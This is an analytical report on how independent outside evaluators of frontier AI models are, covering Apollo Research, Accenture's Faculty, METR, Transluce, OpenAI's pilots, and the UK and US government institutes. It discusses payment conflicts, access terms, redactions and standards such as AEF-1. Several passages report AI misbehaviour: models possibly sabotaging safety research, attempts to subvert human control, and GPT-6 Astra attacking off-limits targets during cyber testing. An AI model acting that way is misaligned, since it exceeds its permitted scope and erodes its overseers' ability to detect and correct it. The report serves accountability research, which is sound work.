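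The product also gives Apollo a reason to alarm people, because a company that sells protection against misbehaving AI agents benefits when people believe that agents misbehave. This doesn't necessarily cancel out its incentive to go easy on developers that might become customers. An evaluator could act on both incentives by describing scheming as a grave problem for the industry while judging particular models leniently. The incentives alone don't show that Apollo has done so.

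Evaluation has become less central to Apollo's research. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls evaluations the organization's "second priority", behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. The stated reason is that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo still does evaluations, though. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI named Apollo as one of its embedded evaluators.

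To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. These directors might stop Apollo from giving up safety research for something more profitable, although the other directors could presumably outvote them. They are much less likely to notice if someone softens a paragraph in a report on an important client's model.

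Apollo was careful about one financial conflict of interest during the change. The new company needed the nonprofit's intellectual property and had an interest in paying too little for it, so an outside firm valued the property and the company paid that price. Apollo could also have an outside firm inspect its fees each year and publicly confirm that they were within the normal range. Its clients could still keep the exact figures private.

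### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will lead the work.

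Faculty was an independent British company with about 400 staff that had worked closely with the UK government. Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026 and said that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty brings technical knowledge that a general consultancy might lack, but its former head now has a senior technology job at Accenture, which relies heavily on Anthropic's products.

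Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, describes each company as "committing" the money, but Anthropic used the word "expect", which leaves it more room to back out. Anthropic's half would average $200 million a year, roughly twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

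It is unclear how much of this money will pay for evaluations and how much for recruitment, training and tools. If Anthropic pays for Accenture's general capacity, it is making the kind of investment in its own evaluator that Apollo's rules forbid. Accenture's half makes more sense if it hopes to sell evaluations to other developers too. Investors seem to have liked the plan, since Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

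Anthropic will pay for the work directly, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says this is not the best arrangement. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but says neither source exists yet. This is a useful admission from a company with an interest in presenting its evaluator as independent. But the lack of a better payment system doesn't explain why Anthropic chose an evaluator with so many other ties to it.

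### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Accenture to sell its Claude models to large companies. They set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Stanciuc describes as its largest deployment anywhere. Anthropic also said the companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products.

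Accenture therefore buys Claude, sells services that use it and will now evaluate it. On a web page advertising these services, Accenture promises clients "full-scale deployment with less risk". Faculty would contradict its parent company's sales pitch if it found that a new Claude model was dangerous.

Using a customer as an evaluator has some advantages. A company that runs its own software on Claude has good reason to look for faults, because it would suffer if the model were unreliable. Accenture also sees how businesses use AI, which Anthropic cites as a benefit. Anthropic would not lightly offend such a large customer, so Accenture may be harder to dismiss than a small nonprofit. Accenture also has an alternative supplier in OpenAI, with which it had announced a similar partnership a week before the Anthropic one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year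 partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025).

These advantages are strongest when the customer can keep its findings private. A customer that finds a flaw can privately demand a repair or a discount, but if it has to publish the flaw, its own clients may ask why it sold them the product. Accenture would want to know about every problem with Claude but would have less reason to make those problems public. Its partnership with OpenAI further complicates its incentives by giving it a commercial interest in Anthropic's competitor as well.

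Accenture's other deals with Anthropic also make the evaluation fee harder to judge. Anthropic could pay an ordinary price for an evaluation and give Accenture a better discount on Claude. Publishing the fee would not reveal the discount, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms of their December deal.

### The hope of renewal and other business

A rule against contingent payment protects an evaluator's fee for the current job, but not its next contract or anything else it sells to the developer or with the developer's help.

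Future income from a developer can matter more to an evaluator than the fee for its current work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million for one evaluation, whatever the result. The evaluator hopes for nine more at the same price and expects another $200 million from joint projects with the developer. A harsh report would put that $209 million at risk. If it raised the chance of losing it all by five percentage points, the expected loss would be about $10.5 million, more than ten times the fee. Even with a rise of half a percentage point, the expected loss would slightly exceed the fee.

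An evaluator with no joint projects would have only the nine future evaluations to lose, and the same five-point rise would cost it $450,000. A small evaluator wouldn't necessarily be braver, though, because if those nine evaluations were most of its income, losing them could put it out of business, while a large consultancy could survive the loss of $209 million.

The five points are an assumption, and the real risk could be close to zero. METR, for example, gained more access to Anthropic after publicly criticising it. Reputation also discourages leniency, because an evaluator that approved everything would eventually be of little use to a developer that wanted to reassure the public. But reputation works slowly as a check when readers can't see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluations could turn into "rubber stamping", as they believe happened in financial auditing before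 the 2008 crisis.

The dates of Accenture's two agreements add to the pressure. Accenture confirmed that the December 2025 partnership would run for three years, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. It should come up for renewal around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five-year evaluation plan. Accenture could then be negotiating the price of Claude while Faculty is deciding how to word a report on it.

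A developer could make an evaluator worry less about renewal by signing one long contract that the developer could end only for serious misconduct. For several years, the evaluator could not lose the work over a harsh report. This wouldn't help in the last year of the contract, or with joint projects.

### Testing both organisations against the auditing safeguards

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from financial and security auditing. (Two of the co-authors were Apollo employees.)

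A conflict register is a public list of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so readers would not have to search for them in the notes to each report. A cooling-off period would make anyone who moves between a developer and an evaluator wait before working on an audit. It would apply in both directions, so an evaluator could not join a developer right after writing a favourable report on it. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Lead auditors should not own shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold.

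Limits on non-audit services are meant for auditors that also sell a client something more lucrative, such as consulting. Read literally, these limits would miss much of Accenture's conflict, because training 30,000 of its own staff on Claude and buying Claude Code are not services to Anthropic. For AI evaluators, the limits would also have to cover purchases from the developer and joint sales. Brundage and colleagues also call for disclosure of any financial or advisory ties, which would at least make such dealings visible.

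Neither organisation does especially well on the public evidence:

| Safeguard | Apollo Research | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Payment independent of results | Promised | No public promise apparent |
| Public conflict register | Not among its published rules | None apparent |
| Cooling-off periods | Not among its published rules | None apparent |
| No financial stake for those who evaluate | Promised for stakes in the developer under evaluation | No public promise apparent |
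| Limits on other business with the developer | Bans grants and investments but not product sales | Extensive other business |
| No heavy dependence on one client | Unclear | Probably met by Accenture as a whole, less certainly by Faculty |

Apollo does better in this comparison, but its rules do not yet adequately cover its new business of selling a monitoring tool. It could fix this fairly easily by refusing to sell the tool to any developer it evaluates, or by publishing the names of its buyers and what they pay. Refusing would be safer but might be expensive, because frontier developers are among the customers that most need such a tool.

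The revenue test makes Accenture look more independent than it is. The company as a whole should pass easily, because Anthropic's payments are unlikely to reach 10% of its income. But Faculty's managers may care more about Faculty's own income. If a quarter of Anthropic's expected $200 million a year reached Faculty as fees, that would be $125,000 for each of the 400 people it had in January 2026, probably enough to make Anthropic one of its most important clients. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit firms can stay below a revenue threshold more easily if they also do other kinds of work, but other work for or with the same developer makes the conflict worse.

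Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from the rest of the company by making their pay and promotion independent of Claude sales and keeping drafts from anyone responsible for the Anthropic partnership until publication. Brundage and colleagues ask for strict boundaries like these between auditing and consulting. The companies may already have agreed on some, but Anthropic says many details of embedded evaluation are still unsettled. Outsiders would also find internal boundaries hard to check, and Accenture's senior managers would still be responsible for both businesses.

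None of these safeguards stops an evaluator from hoping the developer will renew its contract, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from direct payment altogether. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Anthropic said in September that there was still "no settled system" for funding independent evaluation.

Anthropic could test whether paying evaluators affects their findings, because it is working with both METR, which charges nothing, and Accenture, which it pays. It could ask both to assess the same model with the same access, and let each publish its findings before seeing the other's. One disagreement would prove little, because the two organisations use different methods and METR depends on Anthropic for access. But if Accenture's findings were consistently milder over several models, readers would have good reason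 to suspect that payment had influenced them.

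## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: terms of access and publication

Anthropic's work with METR and Accenture is part of a plan that Dario Amodei announced in September 2026. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access that can be as broad as an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some of the worst damage could happen while only the developer's own staff use a model, and the risk depends heavily on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo stood to gain work from this argument, but the incident supports it.

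### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

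On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, in posts that the AI Evaluator Forum cites. The pledges left most details to later contracts between each developer and evaluator.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) was more critical in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating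 ambition*, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The Accord is much weaker than the chief executives' pledges. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could presumably do that by hiring a firm to read its policies, without giving anyone outside access to a model in training. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is a good one,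 and the Accord's voluntary terms do not seem to answer it.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access to its internal tools and systems. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese newspaper article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The six METR employees have company computers, a workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

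Anthropic withholds information including customer data, legally privileged material, and the architecture of its models (their internal design). It reasonably argues that leaked architecture details would be damaging, since evaluators also work with other developers, and that architecture is usually of little use in judging risk. If it becomes relevant, Anthropic's staff can get explicit approval to share it. The METR team must also stay separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

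Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions, but only in categories defined beforehand, such as direct reproductions of confidential intellectual property. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material. It may also say how much access it actually received.

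These are far better terms than METR had for its Frontier Risk Report, from which a developer could withdraw without anyone knowing. Their main weakness is that Anthropic has the final say on whether something falls into one of the categories. If METR disagrees, it can complain in public, but its readers will have to decide whom to believe without seeing the disputed passage.

METR pays for its own staff, in keeping with its rule against taking money from developers. Anthropic is also talking with METR and other nonprofits about a trial in which the nonprofits would fund part of the embedded work.

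Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, Anthropic supplies only what a narrow investigation needs and must approve publication.
- In the middle tier, evaluators see more and may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

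According to 春夏冬, the other partners have more limited publication rights than METR, which suggests they are in the lowest tier. Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays directly, may therefore also need Anthropic's permission to publish.

A lower tier can still involve real scrutiny. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment, but Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review. It is unclear whether Anthropic paid for the review.

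### What Anthropic has redacted

On 20 October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report on whether its models might misbehave when the stakes are high. METR had agreed to the work under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR said that their exchanges before publication had not changed its conclusions.

In its review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. METR had seen the private version of the risk report, which gave examples of past worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, it judged that two ways a model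 might sabotage safety research were more dangerous, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the items omitted from that version.

This is good evidence for embedding evaluators, or at least for sharing private documents with them, because an outsider working from the public version would have been too reassured.

For eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and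 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

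For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only information in preset categories, possibly because the work began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms. But even under the new terms, Anthropic might have been able to redact most of the evidence. Details of how a company speeds up its research are among its most commercially sensitive information, and Anthropic would decide whether they counted as intellectual property.

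Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. A week later Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, and conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Anthropic's reason is a good argument against publication, because a published recipe for faster AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones, and many people who want outside scrutiny also want AI development to slow down. It is a weaker argument against letting a few people outside both organisations read the evidence in confidence, an option that White's letter does not mention.

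The redactions seem to have removed evidence without softening METR's findings. In a companion review published the same day, METR still held that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public therefore knows METR's view but has little means of checking it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for someone else to see it.

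### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

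| Evaluator | What it examines | Size or length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; probably also OpenAI's monitoring | Unclear | METR, which takes no money from developers |
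| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

Apollo normally charges developers a market price, so it would be useful to know whether it is doing so here. Goodfire's role looks least like independent evaluation. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, although the company may hope for another offer.

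Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

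OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security is reasonable, but a developer could use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce would need to say publicly if OpenAI ever rejected someone, and why.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything Transluce learns inside the company. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This second restriction is more troubling, because the main reason for embedding evaluators is to catch problems before release. If Transluce found dangerous behaviour in an internal model, it could not tell the public while the model remained internal.

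However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This lets Transluce bypass the executives responsible for the models. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so this helps only if its members are willing to overrule the company.

Apollo's terms are similar but include an unusual rule on interviews. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is partly reasonable, because an engineer talking informally may be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a way to keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also redact evidence behind Apollo's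 conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but he considers the pilots a retreat from Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement mentions the Accord but not the pledge.

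Apollo has been the most critical participant. It said beforehand that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, later complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

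The limits matter because Apollo is assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Evidence from one part of one model's training bears mostly on the first claim. It provides very little information about internal use, where a single overlooked incident could make the third claim false.

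OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The best defence of its position is that these are pilots, which it calls a "first phase". OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. A company that has never hosted outside evaluators might reasonably start with a few documents and one training run. But the details of the next stage are not final, and Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier.

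Apollo's public complaint is mildly encouraging because Apollo hopes for more work from OpenAI, yet it criticised OpenAI's terms while the pilot was under way, and the agreement allowed it to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. Without it, readers might have mistaken a narrow assessment for a thorough one.

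### AEF-1 and the Forum's open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum already had a standard for agreements like these, called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but relies largely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest.

On 18 September, shortly after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that goes further than they do. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would benefit from wider access and steadier funding.

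The letter proposes that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, a major business partner, on the same day. Under the letter's proposals, developers would host several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who assess risk, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. They would also be able to speak to the company's board, and would have legal protection and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

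The table compares both developers' terms with AEF-1's rule on financial disclosure and with the main conditions in the letter.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Financial dependence disclosed (AEF-1) | Yes: no payment, but free use of models | Yes for Transluce; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire |
| No other significant business with the developer | Apparently met | Apparently met by METR; unclear for the others |
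| Access like a senior employee's | Mostly, with some exclusions | No |
| Redaction only to protect critical interests, through a time-limited process | Preset categories, but Anthropic decides what fits them | Broader; Transluce's terms cover any non-public information |
| Freedom to explain how redactions affect the findings | Yes | Yes for Apollo and Transluce |
| Direct contact with the board | None apparent | Yes for Transluce |
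| Funding and legal protection after an unflattering report | METR has its own donors; no legal protection apparent | No special protection apparent |

Anthropic does better on access and redaction, while OpenAI has the clearer route to a board. Neither developer seems to have offered evaluators much protection against retaliation, though it would be fairly easy to provide. A developer could promise in the contract not to sue over honest conclusions, and not to end access early except for a breach of security.

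The letter's redaction rule might not have made much difference to METR's November report. The rule permits redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic would say it was protecting such interests. Narrowing the permitted grounds for redaction helps only if someone other than the developer decides whether they apply.

### Who checks compliance with AEF-1

To become a signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network, a fact-checker has to satisfy an outside assessor, and the network can withdraw signatory status. AEF-1 appears to have no comparable arrangement. Transluce, for example, plans to document its working conditions against the standard in its own final report. This will help readers by giving them the same information in a consistent form, but the evaluator will be reporting on its own compliance. The Forum's letter says that conditions like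 these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that enforcement is still to come.

Self-certification can be lenient. The letter links to METR's Frontier Risk Report as an example of early adoption of AEF-1. A reader told only that the report followed the standard would probably not guess that the report's terms allowed developers to withdraw silently.

An outside assessor could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the contract between the developer and the evaluator, and check that the published summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important. This would take a few days for each evaluation. Developers would have little reason to refuse, because the assessor would not need access to the models.

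Removal is harder to copy from fact-checking, because a fact-checker controls most of what its code covers, such as its sources, corrections and funding page, while an AI evaluator does not control its access or the developer's redactions. If OpenAI's terms fell short of AEF-1, expelling Transluce would punish the wrong organisation. A sensible scheme would also assess developers and publicly name those that refused the minimum conditions.

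Removal also has to have consequences. The fact-checkers' code became important when Meta made signing it a condition of payment. The Accord could give AEF-1 similar importance if its signatories agreed to use only auditors that an outside assessor had checked against the standard. That would also partly answer Desai's question.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so the regulator keeps people inside who may notice a danger before it reaches the public. The comparison is fair as an explanation of why access is useful. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

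Bank examiners have powers that METR's six employees at Anthropic lack. Gyges objected that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its examiners away, and this is still true under the October terms. The law also entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records, and if they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop and can fine it. METR's employees see what Anthropic has agreed to show them, and if they concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could disregard their advice.

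Legal powers don't guarantee a good result. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time, even though they had the authority to do so.

Examiners also have firmer standards to apply, such as a legal minimum for a bank's capital. Cotra worries that AI evaluation cannot develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments, and therefore wants developers and evaluators to publish the evidence itself.

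Bank supervision is also paid for differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks in the United States, gets most of its budget from fees those banks pay. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but a bank that dislikes its examination cannot withhold the fee or hire a different examiner. The developers could copy this arrangement only if they gave up choosing their own evaluators.

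METR can publish its conclusions, which gives it an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. But because METR relies heavily on publicity, redaction harms it more than it would harm a regulator. An examiner who finds a problem in secret records can still have the agency act on it, whereas when Anthropic redacts METR's best evidence, METR can only ask the public to trust its conclusions.

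## Government AI evaluators in the United Kingdom and the United States

The best-known government AI evaluators, in Britain and the United States, don't seem to have powers like those of bank examiners, who also work for a government. They test unreleased models because developers agree to it, and neither appears able to stop a release.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff. Besides its funding of £66 million a year, it lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

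Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until autumn 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Almeida (2026) reports in *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* that the 2026 spending bill included $10 million for the centre, roughly a ninth of its British counterpart's budget.

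| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal power over developers | None apparent | None apparent |
| Source of unreleased models | Developers' cooperation | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Control of publication | Apparently the institute, within limits that protect secrets | White House officials have reportedly intervened |
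| Leadership in late 2026 | Interim director | No permanent leader |

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes a good case for government evaluators by pointing out that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A charity, for example, can't easily find out whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work. Public funding also means that government evaluators don't need fees from developers, though they still depend on developers for access to their models.

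### The conflicts of interest of a state

A government may regulate a developer, buy its products, want its investment and support it against foreign rivals. These roles give it different reasons to favour a particular verdict on a model. A ministry that has just put a chatbot on its website won't want to hear that the model is unsafe, and one hoping for a new data centre won't want to offend the company that might build it. Rivalry with another country gives a government reason to be lenient towards domestic models and severe towards foreign ones.

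The American centre's parent department has several of these roles. It awards large sums to technology companies, including $500 million to the AI firm SandboxAQ, according to NIST. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them. That could make its work more useful, but an American developer might then lose government business because of a poor result.

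A government can also be hostile to a developer. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict a new model to government-approved users while the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of AI. A developer in such a dispute may reasonably worry that officials will use a bad test result against it.

Unlike India's fact-check unit, neither the British nor the American evaluator exists to judge claims about its own government. But if a government has adopted or promoted a product, some of its own reputation is at stake when its evaluator tests that product.

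### Britain's agreements with developers

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with three developers, each of which combines safety work with something else the government wants:

- **Anthropic, February 2025.** The parties would explore using Claude in public services, and Anthropic would work with the institute on security risks.
- **OpenAI, July 2025.** They would explore investment in AI infrastructure and the use of OpenAI's models in government, and share more technical information with the institute.
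- **Google DeepMind, December 2025.** The company would open an automated laboratory in Britain, give scientists access to its tools and explore uses in education, alongside research with the institute.

These memoranda are statements of intent, not purchase contracts, but at least one company has gone further. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with support for job seekers.

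Combining AI testing with procurement and investment gives Britain some leverage. A developer that hopes to sell to the health service has a reason to keep letting the institute test its models, even when it dislikes the results. But the developer also gains leverage, because it can move a planned investment to another country. The same department is responsible for both the institute and attracting AI companies, so one minister has to choose between them if they conflict.

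No public evidence shows that any of these agreements changed a test result. The government could reduce the risk by putting the terms of testing in separate public agreements that would remain in force if an investment deal collapsed. Google DeepMind's research partnership with the institute partly follows this approach, since it has its own memorandum.

Ministers can also change what the institute studies. On the day they announced the Anthropic agreement, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology news site DIGIT reported that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The timing was unfortunate, because bias matters more when a government plans to use a model in public services. If an assistant gave worse advice to job seekers who write imperfect English, it would not threaten national security, but the people affected would want someone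 independent to test for the problem. Other public bodies could run such tests, though they may not have the institute's access to models.

The institute's staff have close ties to both the companies and the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Her advisory role probably helps the institute's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but it also gives a senior evaluator a second job in which the government's convenience matters.

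### What the British institute publishes

The institute does publish findings that developers are unlikely to welcome. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's model. In simulations where its task was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, the model also attacked off-limits targets, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had turned off the filters designed to block such behaviour, so the results show what the model would attempt without them rather than what ordinary users could get it to do.

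In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that both models could break into a relatively secure simulated company network without human help, again with safeguards off. The institute published the full paper itself, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

In a 2024 statement of its approach, the institute said it would publish only some of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Its testing agreements with developers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have delayed or shortened either report. They also can't tell how many unfavourable results remain private. The institute could publish a yearly count of the models it tested and the reports it released without revealing secrets.

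Findings that would embarrass the British government are harder to find. To its credit, the institute has published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, apparently the institute's own. Publishing a critical report on a model that a British department was already using would be a harder test of its independence, but no such report seems to be public.

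### The American centre's new name and mission

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described its new role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. A week earlier, Lutnick had said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

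Some advocates of AI safety were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. This was partly right, since the centre kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated the older two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI plan.

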